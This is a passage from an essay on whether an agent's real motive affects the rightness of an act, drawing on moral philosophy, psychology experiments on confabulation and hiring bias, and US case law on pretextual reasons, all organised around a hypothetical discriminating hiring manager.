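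He also thinks Scanlon's premise would excuse too much. Suppose a man could easily save a stranger but cares nothing for her and has nothing to gain. Her need is the only reason to save her, and he doesn't see it as a reason. If he can't choose to see it as one, then on Scanlon's premise he can't choose to save her, and it isn't wrong for him to let her die. He thinks nobody should accept that conclusion, because we expect people to think harder about what counts as a reason and condemn them if they don't.

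A case of Thomson's is harder for McMahan. Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is plainly permissible for him to give it to her. McMahan says that this depends on whether "permissible" means permissible given the facts, given Alfred's evidence or given his beliefs. He adds that Alfred is not permitted to give it to her *with the intention of killing her*, and that even if he isn't obliged to give up such a rare medicine, we should encourage him to do so.

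It is uncomfortable to call an act impermissible and hope that someone does it. McMahan accepts this because he thinks we are mainly responsible for our own intentions. A commander may even send the terror bomber on a justified mission if the only other pilot would probably miss. Thomson and McMahan agree that Alfred's wife should get the medicine and that he is trying to murder her. They disagree about whether "impermissible" applies to his giving it to her or only to the murder he is attempting.

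### Motives that change what happens

Sverdlik calls a motive "deontically relevant" if it can change whether an act is obligatory, wrong or merely permissible. This means that two acts of the same type can fall into different categories because their motives differ. He argues that even consequentialists should accept that this happens, though only rarely.

One argument against Sverdlik is that a motive comes before the act, whereas a consequentialist cares about what comes after. He answers that a motive keeps guiding an act until the act is finished. For example, someone who kills for revenge may leave the victim's wallet, while someone who kills from greed will take it.

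He imagines two teenagers whose family expects them to visit their grandmother. One loves playing cards with her. The other finds the visits tedious, goes only because she thinks she ought to, and can't hide her boredom. Sverdlik assigns units of happiness to what each of them could do:

| | Granddaughter | Grandmother | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card player visits | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The card player stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |
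| The dutiful one visits | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| The dutiful one stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |

A utilitarian should therefore say that the card player acts rightly in visiting and that the dutiful granddaughter acts wrongly.

The example doesn't isolate the motive. If the dutiful granddaughter hid her boredom so well that her grandmother enjoyed her visit as much as the card player's, the total would be 5, the same as if she had stayed away. Visiting would then be permissible, even though she would still be going from duty. Her motive made the original visit wrong only because it came with boredom that her grandmother could see.

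Moore's theory of value could give motives a more direct role, although Moore himself denied that they affect rightness. He held that some attitudes, such as the love of what is right, are good in themselves. Suppose an act would produce 10 units of value and the alternative 12. If someone would do the first act from a motive worth 3 units, its total rises to 13, which makes it the right act. Sverdlik finds this kind of theory less plausible than one that counts only the motive's effects.

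Some virtue ethicists go much further and say that an action is right if and only if it expresses a virtuous motive. As *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* points out, they then have to explain how anyone can do the right thing for the wrong reason.

Liezl van Zyl doubts even the modest claim that a change of motive alone sometimes changes whether an act is right. In *Motive and Right Action* (2010), she examines cases that seem to support it and argues that each can be explained another way, as the grandmother's case certainly can.

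### Two equally qualified applicants

Racial discrimination is more difficult to explain away. A reviewer of Audi's book uses it to argue that people do sometimes have obligations about their motives. Alice, who is White, and Burt, who is Black, apply for the same job and are equally well qualified. The argument runs:

1. Neither has a greater claim to the job, so the employer may hire Alice and reject Burt.
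2. If the employer rejects Burt out of racial animosity, he subjects Burt to racial discrimination and wrongs him.
3. The employer has an obligation not to do that.
4. But he may reject Burt, so long as he doesn't do it from that motive.
5. So his obligation is not to act from a certain motive.

Audi can answer some similar arguments by appealing to intentions. Striking a match is usually harmless, but it is wrong if I strike it to burn down a building. Audi can say that my intention makes it attempted arson, a type of deed we are obliged not to do, whatever our motive. This reply doesn't work in Burt's case, because an unprejudiced employer could have the same intention, to give the job to Alice and turn Burt away.

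Ross would object that the employer can't get rid of his animosity by deciding to. The reviewer answers that the employer should toss a coin. He may be unable to reject Burt from a better motive, but he can keep his hostility from determining the decision, provided he abides by the toss. If he tosses again whenever Burt wins, Burt's race still determines who gets the job.

Tossing a coin is suitable only because Alice and Burt are equally good. In the version of our case with the three-year minimum, a toss might get the applicant an interview that the firm's rule doesn't allow. The manager should instead have applied the rule before he looked at the photographs, or asked a colleague to decide.

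Two alternative explanations of the kind van Zyl looks for fail to show that an employer's actual reason is irrelevant to the wrong of discrimination. The first is that a hostile employer will go on to reject other Black applicants, so we should object to his future conduct. But the employer would wrong Burt even if he were retiring that afternoon. The second, better explanation is that the employer used an unfair rule for choosing between applicants, and that his feelings are irrelevant. This would explain why an employer with no hostility of his own, who rejects Burt to please prejudiced clients, also discriminates. But using a rule that counts Burt's race against him means treating his race as a reason, so the employer's actual reason is still part of the wrong even if animosity is not.

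Scanlon treats discrimination as an exception to his general view. He defines an act's "meaning" as the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to act for the reason he does. Racial discrimination expresses the view that some people are inferior or socially unacceptable. Because many people share this view, its targets lose access to important goods and opportunities. Acting on racist reasons can be impermissible because it helps sustain an unjust practice of publicly marking a group as inferior.

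The reviewer asks how the motive itself makes this contribution when other people can see only the public features of the employer's action. This is a serious problem when the reason is hidden. If our manager writes "not enough experience" and everyone believes him, his rejection doesn't publicly mark anyone as inferior. An explanation that depended on publicity would imply that secret discrimination is less objectionable than open discrimination, and that a good pretext helps to excuse it. Scanlon can reply that hidden discrimination still takes opportunities away from people who have too few. That is true, but the applicant below the three-year minimum would have lost this opportunity anyway.

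Lillehammer thinks Scanlon looks for a deeper explanation than we need. In his example, I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent contest in the first round. It's true, and they would have found out eventually, but I tell them just to humiliate you. Lillehammer argues that my reason helps determine what kind of act this is, and that anyone who recognizes it as deliberate humiliation already knows why it is wrong.

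This may explain why the actual reason matters only in some cases. A swimmer can rescue a child for any reason, but nobody can discriminate against someone because of her race unless her race is part of the reason. The hiring manager met his obligation to follow the firm's rule, which he could do for any reason, but he was also obliged not to treat the applicant's race as a reason to reject her.

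### The officer who did not know

Criminal lawyers have their own version of this dispute, about justification. In *R v Dadson*, an English case of 1850, a constable named Dadson was guarding a wood when he shot and wounded a man who was running away with stolen wood. The law allowed an officer to shoot an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only if the thief had earlier convictions for it. This thief had them, but Dadson didn't know that. The court upheld Dadson's conviction for the shooting.

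Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, discusses the "motivational thesis", which would support this result. The thesis is that someone is justified in doing something if and only if she does it for the right kind of reason. Its defenders disagree about which kind that is.

John Gardner held that a justified action must be done for an *undefeated* reason. Such a reason is permissible to act on and, together with the other permissible reasons for the action, weighs at least as much as the reasons against it. Andrew Simester objects with a case in which an attacker means to push a woman aside and kill the person behind her. She doesn't know anyone is there, and kills the attacker merely to avoid being pushed. Avoiding a push is a very weak reason, but together with the reason to save the other person's life, it outweighs the reason not to kill the attacker. On Gardner's view she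 is therefore justified, even though she was willing to kill a man just to avoid a push.

Simester concludes that to be justified, a person must act on a *sufficient* reason, meaning one that is weighty enough by itself. Edwards thinks this is still too lenient. In his example, a surgeon operates to save a patient's life and succeeds. The patient had consented, but the surgeon never checked because she would have operated anyway. Saving the patient's life is a sufficient reason once he has consented, so on Simester's view she is justified. Edwards thinks she is culpable because she ignored her patient's right to refuse.

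He proposes that a person is justified only if she meets three conditions:

- She acts for a certain reason.
- That reason is in fact undefeated.
- She has reasonable grounds for regarding it as undefeated.

The surgeon and the woman who kills to avoid a push both fail the last condition. Dadson seems to fail it too, since he had no good grounds for thinking he was allowed to shoot someone just for stealing wood.

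Edwards's objections to Gardner and Simester rely on their shared premise that nobody can be both justified in an act and culpable for it. He doesn't argue for this premise. Someone who rejected it could say that the surgeon was both justified in operating and culpable for how she went about it.

Edwards also argues for his view by comparing a justified act to a basket scored through skill. If a gust of wind blows a badly aimed ball through the hoop, the player scores, but not because of her skill. Similarly, he thinks an act is justified only if the agent does what the reasons support, and does it because she responded competently to them.

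This comparison makes justification something like an achievement, and Edwards accepts that an act can lack it and still be permissible. Suppose someone makes a reasonable mistake about her reason for acting, but a fact she doesn't know supports the act anyway. Edwards says she does nothing impermissible and isn't culpable, but she isn't justified either. So even if the court was right about Dadson, it doesn't follow that his ignorance made the shooting impermissible. Given the facts, an officer was allowed to shoot this thief.

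### A good reason that did no work

The manager can correctly say that the firm's three-year minimum gave him a good reason to reject the applicant. How much this helps him depends on whether permissibility requires that a good reason existed, that it was available to him, or that he acted on it.

Ross and Audi hold that it is enough for the reason to exist. On their view, the firm's rule can make turning her away permissible, and it would have done so even if the manager had left the form blank. Scanlon would say the same about most decisions, but he makes an exception for discrimination.

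Hlobil argues in *Explaining Deontic Status by Good Reasoning* that an action is permissible for someone if and only if a good practical inference that leads to it is available to him. The manager had the applicant's file on his desk and knew the firm's rule, so he could have reasoned his way to rejecting her, though it is odd that he should benefit from a file he didn't bother to read. Dadson is in a worse position because he couldn't have reasoned from convictions he had never heard of.

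Some defenders of double effect have answered Thomson in a similar way. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, uses the distinction between types and tokens to avoid making permissibility depend on a particular agent's character. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, considers versions that refer to possible intentions. If an act is permissible whenever someone *could* do it with a good intention, the manager's rejection is permissible, but so is the terror bomber's attack, because the tactical bomber could have carried out the same attack. Under such a version, bombing a hospital with nothing military nearby would still be wrong, but there would no longer be a difference in permissibility between the two pilots' attacks.

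Matthew Hanser holds that the manager acted permissibly only if he acted on the good reason. On what he calls the inferential account, roughly, someone acts impermissibly if and only if the reasons he acts for are insufficient to justify him in doing what he does. The applicant's race does nothing to justify rejecting her, so the manager acted impermissibly, and a reason he didn't act on can't change that. The reviewer's argument about Burt leads to the same verdict, without implying that reasons matter to permissibility in every case.

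This verdict on the manager seems right. It still allows the firm to reject the applicant under its rule, provided that someone actually applies the rule to her, so it doesn't give her a right to an interview. The good reason affects what she lost, since she wouldn't have got the job anyway, but she still has a complaint that the manager counted her race against her.

An idle reason matters even less to moral worth, the credit or blame that someone earns by acting. According to Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits both hold that people earn credit when they respond to what is actually morally good, and blame when they fail to. The Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks to enrich her husband may have chosen the right policy, but she earns no credit for reducing child obesity, because that isn't why she did it.

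An agent's belief about whether his action is right doesn't settle its moral worth either. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although he thinks it is wrong. On Arpaly's view he deserves credit, because he acts out of concern for Jim. If we asked him to justify himself, he might give a much less flattering reason, that he was too weak to do his duty.

The employer's reason for tossing a coin can also change the moral worth of his action without changing whether it is permissible. If he tosses it because he thinks it would be unfair to Burt to let his hostility decide, he deserves some credit, even though he is still hostile. He deserves none if he tosses it only because his lawyer told him to, but his treatment of Burt is just as permissible.

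## How well do people know the reasons they act on?

The employer who tosses a coin to keep his hostility out of a decision must know that he is hostile. A manager who turns against an applicant when he sees her photograph, but sincerely believes he rejected her for inexperience, doesn't know that he is hostile to her. Psychologists have looked for such mistakes by changing something that affects people's choices and then asking them why they made those choices.

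### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passersby said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices, according to Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. Chance alone would produce a spread this uneven less than 2 per cent of the time. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

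Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices by changing how the garments smelled. They admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves, so we can't use their studies to estimate how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

They explain this by arguing that people often work out a plausible cause for their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. In another study that supports this, they gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown, but removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the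 same effect. Since both groups gave similar answers, those who had read the description probably didn't base theirs on observing their own reactions.

Later work on position has had mixed results. Nakajima and colleagues cite one replication with mixed findings and another that found a preference for the right only when people were in a hurry. In a Californian study, supermarket shoppers preferred the middle of three rows. In Nakajima and colleagues' own field studies in Japan, customers at a campus cafeteria took about twice as many chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left, and supermarket shoppers also favoured the right. An earlier experiment by Nakajima and others suggests that people favour the right because they reach with their right hand. The researchers put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, who then picked items off a shelf with the other hand. Those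 using their right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the right-most row, and those using their left took 63 per cent from the left-most.

So position can clearly affect choices, though not always in the same direction. The two field studies didn't ask anyone for a reason, so they didn't test the more interesting half of the stocking result, which is that people denied position had influenced them.

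### Swapped photographs

Another limitation of the stocking study is that we cannot tell which people took the right-most pair because of its position and which would have taken it wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who gave reasons they could not have acted on.

Researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People immediately noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Even including swaps that people only claimed afterwards to have noticed, the total was no more than 26 per cent. People noticed more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but it made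 no difference whether the two faces were similar.

Those who missed the swap usually gave reasons for their supposed choice. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had. One participant had picked a blonde woman but said she chose the picture because of the woman's dark hair. Others still seemed to be describing the original. One man, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said he had picked her because she smiled. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

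Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Their experiment doesn't establish the radical reading they mention, on which people normally make up their reasons and truthful reports are the exception. Someone holding a photograph she believes she chose has good evidence that she liked the face, so it makes sense to look for what she liked about it. The same method could often give the right answer when nobody has tampered with the evidence. But an applicant shouldn't take a manager's fluent, confident explanation of his decision as a sign that the manager knows his reason.

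The basic effect seems robust. In a version with tastes and smells, Hall (2010) reports that people noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, applied the method to investments and pensions, and Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, applied it to eyewitness identification. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to resume the work on self-reports, which they say nobody was continuing despite the fame of the 1977 article.

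### Credentials that change hands

A manager knows which applicant he rejected, so choice blindness doesn't explain how he could be wrong about his reason. Studies of hiring come closer to his case. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions in which the candidates differed by sex or race. In one, men chose between two candidates for a construction job, one with more education and the other with more experience. The researchers varied which candidate was a woman. Participants tended to favour the man and to value whichever qualification he had. In some of the other studies, participants did the same to favour a group they didn't belong to.

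One such decision reveals nothing. A manager who prefers a well-educated white man to an experienced Black woman, and says that education matters more, may have thought so for years. But suppose 200 managers read the same two files. A random half see a white name on the file with more education and a Black name on the file with more experience, and the other half see the names the other way round. These invented figures show how many of each hundred might call education decisive:

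| | White candidate has more education | Black candidate has more education |
|---|---|---|
| The standard doesn't depend on race | 55 | 55 |
| The standard follows the white candidate | 70 | 40 |

The researchers assign the files at random, so the two groups should value education about equally before they read any names. If race did not affect the standard managers give, about as many in each group should call education decisive. In the second row, race must have changed the stated standard for at least 30 in every 100 managers, and for more if some shifted in favour of the Black candidate.

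We still don't know which managers they were. Axt (2018), in *The Judgment Bias Task*, makes a related complaint that studies like Norton and colleagues' can't compare how biased individual participants are, partly because each gives only one response. Asking the same manager about many pairs would help, although he might begin to guess what the study was about. (Researchers who run comparable tests on language models can give the same model both versions of a file.)

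The swap also doesn't separate liars from sincere rationalizers, because a manager who knows he is discriminating would shift his standard too. Norton and colleagues think that people who shift their standards appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found some evidence of sincerity in a 2005 study, in which participants assessed a male or female applicant for police chief who either was streetwise or had more formal education. Participants rated a credential as more important when a male applicant had it, and those who shifted their standards considered themselves *more* objective.

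The applicant's sex did not affect what participants thought of the applicant's traits. Unlike the manager who considers five years of experience too little because the applicant is Black, participants saw the credentials accurately but changed their minds about how much they mattered.

In a further experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen had participants commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. They concluded that shifting the criteria helped cause the discrimination. If so, "rationalization" may be the wrong word, since a participant who chose a man for his education did act on his education, and the man's sex explains why education seemed so important. But the choices would be the same if some participants wanted the man from the start and would not choose him without a respectable reason, which the earlier commitment took away.

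The original result has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) repeated the police-chief study with a much larger sample and an analysis plan registered in advance. Uhlmann was a co-author. Male evaluators favoured women overall, especially after the researchers had made them feel objective. Only female evaluators discriminated against women, and that finding disappeared in some alternative analyses. Participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that favoured female candidates, the reverse of the original pattern.

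Tierney and colleagues suspect that some men were trying not to look sexist, because participants who had done similar studies before were more likely to favour women. In one new test, men favoured women less after a blow to their self-image, which partly supports the original theory. The failure to replicate is a reason to be cautious about Norton and colleagues' studies too, which use much the same design. It is strong evidence against the claim that evaluators reliably shift their standards to favour men, but weaker evidence against the claim that people shift their standards to suit the candidate they prefer, because some participants in the replication seem to have done this for women.

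### Did the shoppers misreport their reasons?

Sandis accuses psychologists who study confabulation of confusing the reasons *why* people act with the reasons *for which* they act. The position of the stockings helps to explain why a shopper chose the right-most pair, but that doesn't mean she thought its position counted in its favour. If she chose it because she thought it had the finest knit, she gave her reason correctly and was wrong only about the knit. Like Frank in Sandis's hiring example, she didn't know where her belief came from.

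*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also defends the shoppers, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, a person could be aware of how she decided without knowing what caused her to think that way.

An older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss shows how much these defences can explain. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and the person typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint. If Maier had first shown them a useless hint, they credited that and denied that the swinging cord had helped. They were wrong about what gave them the idea, but they knew they were making a pendulum to bring the cord within reach. None of them made one *for the reason that*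 Maier had touched a cord.

Sandis's distinction doesn't show that every report is correct, though. The person who says she chose a blonde woman for her dark hair is not reporting a consideration she acted on. The distinction also doesn't help with another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said this had made them like him less. Students who saw the warm version tended to find the same features attractive. Dislike of the teacher seems to have caused the irritation, not the other way round. The manager who dislikes an applicant, and only then finds her experience inadequate, would make the same mistake if he said her experience had put him off.

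The interviewer in the stocking study asked people for their reasons only after they had announced their choices, so the study can't show which description fits the shoppers. If a shopper thought the right-most pair was finer before she chose it, Sandis is right about her. If she picked it first and then looked for something to praise, she misreported her reason.

There is also evidence that people can report what they weighed up. In a 2023 preprint, Adam Morris and colleagues had people choose between options with several attributes and say how much weight they gave each one. These reports agreed fairly well with the weights the researchers inferred from the choices. People may therefore know quite a lot about how they compare options and still miss an influence, such as position or race, that they don't think of as a consideration.

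### Is rationalization useful?

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman asks why people invent reasons for what they have done and then believe them. He argues that much of our behaviour comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which can contain useful information we have never put into words. When we work out what beliefs and desires would have made our behaviour sensible, and then adopt them, we make this information available for reasoning.

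Suppose a woman has never eaten a certain mushroom because nobody in her village does. When asked why, she says it is poisonous. That wasn't her reason, since she had never thought about it. But the custom may well have begun when people fell ill, so her new belief has a fair chance of being true, and she can use it when she cooks for a stranger. Cushman calls rationalization a useful fiction. The fiction is that she reasoned her way to avoiding the mushroom, when she was only following custom.

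In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel make what seems to be the strongest objection. They argue that something irrelevant, such as self-interest, typically makes a rationalizer favour a conclusion and then biases their search for arguments for it. They deny that the typical rationalizer acts first and explains later, and they think Cushman's theory explains less than he intends and obscures the harm that rationalization does. The manager who sees an applicant's photograph and then searches her file for an objection fits their description, and he starts searching before he acts.

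In another commentary, Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka question whether rationalizing makes our beliefs more accurate. They suggest that it mainly benefits us by making us more predictable, and so more attractive as partners in cooperation. A manager who comes to believe in his own experience requirement might apply it more consistently afterwards, however he arrived at it.

Despite both objections, Cushman's theory can still be right about some rationalizations, since he doesn't claim that all of them are accurate. It works best when the habit behind the behaviour has been tested by its results, as the village's avoidance of the mushroom presumably was. The manager's habit of distrusting Black applicants may never be tested this way, because he doesn't see how the people he rejects would have done the job. If he asks himself what would make his rejection sensible, he will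 form a false belief about how much experience the job needs.

### Does sincerity excuse the manager?

The rationalizer doesn't lie to the applicant, but like the liar, he denied her an interview because of her race. Some philosophers might hesitate to say that he treated her race as a reason if it merely caused him to dislike her. That distinction affects how we describe the wrong, but she lost the interview either way.

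In *Uncertainty in Hiring Does Not Justify Affirmative Action*, Mulligan sets out the common view that an employer who passes over the best-qualified candidate because of race does her an injustice, since she deserves the job on merit. On this view, the injustice is the same whether or not the employer knows why he did it. An employer who lies about his reason and one who rationalizes it both owe her the job, or some compensation if it has gone to someone else.

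They may still deserve different amounts of blame. Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) considers people who do wrong out of ignorance they could have corrected earlier. Their ignorance is culpable if their failure to correct it was. Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that this excuses far more people than we might expect. In his view, a person is to blame for the earlier failure only if he knew at the time that he was failing in a duty, or if his ignorance of that duty was itself culpable, which depends on the same test applied to a still earlier failure. A manager who never suspected that he needed to check his own reasons might be blameless.

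Arpaly's view of Huckleberry Finn suggests a different answer. If Huck deserves credit for a concern for Jim that he doesn't recognize as good, a manager can deserve blame for contempt he hasn't noticed, even if he never knowingly did wrong beforehand. This seems right when contempt moved him. It is less convincing for a manager whose response to a photograph came from a quick association he would reject if he noticed it. How much we should blame him depends more on whether he took reasonable care.

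The experiments suggest that being careful takes more than introspection. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers considered whether position had influenced them and still got it wrong. The manager also can't simply correct for a bias in a known direction, because the evaluators in Tierney and colleagues' replication leaned the opposite way from those in the original study. He can do more by writing down the required experience before he opens any files, by having someone remove the photographs, or by comparing his decisions about white and Black applicants with similar records.

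Some evidence besides Uhlmann and Cohen's suggests that deciding on a standard in advance helps. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people read about studies comparing home care with day care for children. People who had not first said which research method they thought more valid criticized the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs. Those who had said so did not show this bias.

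A shopper has no duty to take these precautions before choosing stockings, but the manager has a strong one because he controls something other people need, they can't see how he decides, and racial bias is a well-known problem in hiring. He can also take most of the precautions with little effort. If he skips them, his sincerity is a weak excuse for telling the applicant something false about why he rejected her.

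The liar owes her the truth, and he can tell her at once. The rationalizer can't sincerely confess to a reason he doesn't believe he had. But if she challenges him, he can tell her he saw her photograph before he read her work history. He can also ask a colleague to compare her file with those of the white applicants he interviewed. If several of them had no more experience than she did, he should withdraw his explanation and let someone else reconsider her application. If he keeps telling her she lacked experience, he can no longer claim to be honestly mistaken.

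## How do courts treat a stated reason that was not the real one?

If the rejected applicant sues, the firm's lawyers will probably repeat what the manager wrote on the form, and the court will have to decide how much it matters that he acted for a different reason. American courts have no single answer. They hold a government agency to the reason it recorded, ignore a police officer's motive for stopping a car, and try to find out an employer's actual reason. Occasionally they set aside an official decision because the official made up the reason for it.

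### The reason on the record

Chenery and other managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, bought shares in it while it was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganization, refused to let them convert these shares on the terms it allowed other shareholders. It found no fraud, but said courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to make such purchases.

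The SEC issued an order against a company's managers because it read earlier court decisions as forbidding their stock purchases during a reorganization. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that those decisions did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's experience with reorganizations justified the order anyway, but the Court refused to uphold it on that ground because the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order. The SEC then reached the same result again, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

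Courts judge an agency's action by the grounds the agency gave when it acted. If those grounds fail, the court sets the action aside, even if the agency could have given better ones. The original argument for this rule is that Congress gave the decision to the agency. A court that upheld an action for a reason the agency never adopted would be making the agency's decision for it.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, ended it in 2017 because the Attorney General had told her it was unlawful. Nine months later her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum that added policy reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, refused to consider the new reasons because Nielsen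 had chosen to defend the old decision rather than make a new one. He argued that requiring agencies to give their reasons on time lets people hold them to account and spares challengers from having to answer changing justifications. The Court then set the decision aside because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the programme's other benefits, or how far people had come to rely on the programme.

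Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule exists to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, whereas Nielsen was the head of the agency. Critics more often complain that the rule makes agencies redo their paperwork and reach the same result, as the SEC did. But agencies don't always reach the same result. The administration that lost in *Regents* left office in January 2021 without having ended the programme.

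The rule holds an agency to the reason it recorded but does not establish that the agency acted on that reason. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court said that judges should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. An agency that records a sound reason but acts on a different one will therefore usually win.

### A motive that doesn't count

In June 1993, plainclothes police looking for drugs were patrolling part of Washington, D.C., in an unmarked car. They saw a truck wait at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds, then turn without signalling and speed off. When they stopped it, an officer saw what looked like bags of crack cocaine in the hands of the passenger, Michael Whren.

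Whren and the driver, both Black, argued that the police had used the traffic violations as an excuse to look for drugs. Local police rules barred plainclothes officers in unmarked cars from making traffic stops unless a violation immediately threatened someone's safety. The two men therefore proposed that courts should ask whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for the reason given.

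In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to judge traffic stops by whether a reasonable officer would have made them. If the police have probable cause to believe that a driver has broken a traffic law, the stop is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, whatever their motive. Justice Scalia argued that constitutional protection should not vary from place to place as police rules do. He also thought it would be harder to work out what a hypothetical reasonable officer would have done than what a real one was thinking. He said drivers who think the police stopped them because of their race can still complain, but under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection rather than the Fourth Amendment.

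An arrest can be lawful even if the officer states the wrong ground for it. In *Devenpeck v. Alford* (2004), police arrested a man for tape-recording them, which was legal. The Court held that the arrest could still be lawful if the facts the officers knew gave them probable cause to arrest him for another offense. Because the officers must know those facts, this rule would not have helped Constable Dadson, who did not know about the thief's earlier convictions.

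The main criticism of *Whren* is that traffic codes are so detailed that an officer who follows almost any car for long enough can find a violation. If the violation settles whether the stop was reasonable, the police can choose whom to follow by race. The equal protection claim that Scalia recommended is hard to bring. A month earlier, in *United States v. Armstrong*, the Court had held that defendants who say prosecutors singled them out by race must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people of other races before they can demand the government's files.

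Washington State's supreme court took the opposite approach in 1999, holding that the state constitution forbids pretextual stops. In *State v. Arreola* (2012), it allowed stops in which the officer had two motives, if the traffic violation was an "actual, conscious, and independent cause" of the stop. Judges in Washington therefore have to determine the officer's actual motives, an inquiry Scalia avoided, and the officer is usually the main witness.

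### What moved the employer

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject people "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court applying it has to look for the employer's actual reason, since the same rejection can be lawful or unlawful depending on that reason.

The usual method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, was laid off by an aircraft manufacturer and then joined a protest in which drivers blocked the roads to its plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics, it rejected his application, citing the protest. The Supreme Court accepted that this could be a lawful reason but held that Green must have a chance to show it was a pretext, for example with evidence that the company had kept white workers who did something comparable.

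Our applicant would go through the same three steps:

1. She makes a basic case. On the list of elements in the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), she would show that she is Black, that she was qualified, that the firm turned her away, and that it treated someone who isn't Black better. If the firm says nothing, the court presumes discrimination.
2. The firm gives a lawful reason, "not enough experience". It has to produce some evidence for this, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone yet.
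3. She tries to show that this was not the real reason. She can point to her five years in the trade, to white applicants with the same record who got interviews, and to the manager's having told the board that the problem was her salary.

The plaintiff bears the burden of persuading the court that the firm discriminated, and this burden never shifts to the firm. The steps are meant to make the firm commit to a reason, because she can't easily disprove one it hasn't given.

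If the jury decides that the manager's explanation is false, it may infer discrimination, but it doesn't have to. This rule comes from *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house, lost his job after his employer accused him of breaking its rules. The trial judge didn't believe that the violations were the real reason. He also wasn't convinced that the reason was race, because Hicks's supervisor might have disliked him personally, although the employer had never offered this explanation. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Hicks did not automatically win just because the judge had rejected the employer's reason.

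Justice Souter, dissenting, thought that this rewarded employers for lying. It also meant that an employee could refute the only reason her employer gave and still lose because of a reason nobody had mentioned. This is unfair to our applicant in one respect, since she prepared her case to answer the manager's claim about her experience. But the majority was right that a lie does not necessarily prove discrimination. If the manager wrote "not enough experience" to hide that he wanted to keep the job for his nephew, he lied to her, but he did not reject her because of her race.

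After *Hicks*, some lower courts demanded further evidence of discrimination even from employees who had shown that the stated reason was false. The Supreme Court rejected this requirement in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). The company said it fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, for keeping poor attendance records, but he produced evidence that he had kept them properly. The Court held that a basic case and good evidence that the employer's reason is false will usually be enough to support a verdict for the employee. It reasoned that juries may generally treat a lie about an important fact as evidence of guilt, and that an employer is in the best position to say why it acted. The Court allowed exceptions, such as when the record conclusively shows another, lawful reason.

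A true reason that the manager didn't act on is much harder to challenge than a false one. In the version of the case with the three-year minimum, our applicant has nobody to compare herself with if the firm has also turned away every white applicant who fell short of the minimum. She would need something like a computer log showing that the manager rejected her before he opened her work history.

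### When there was more than one reason

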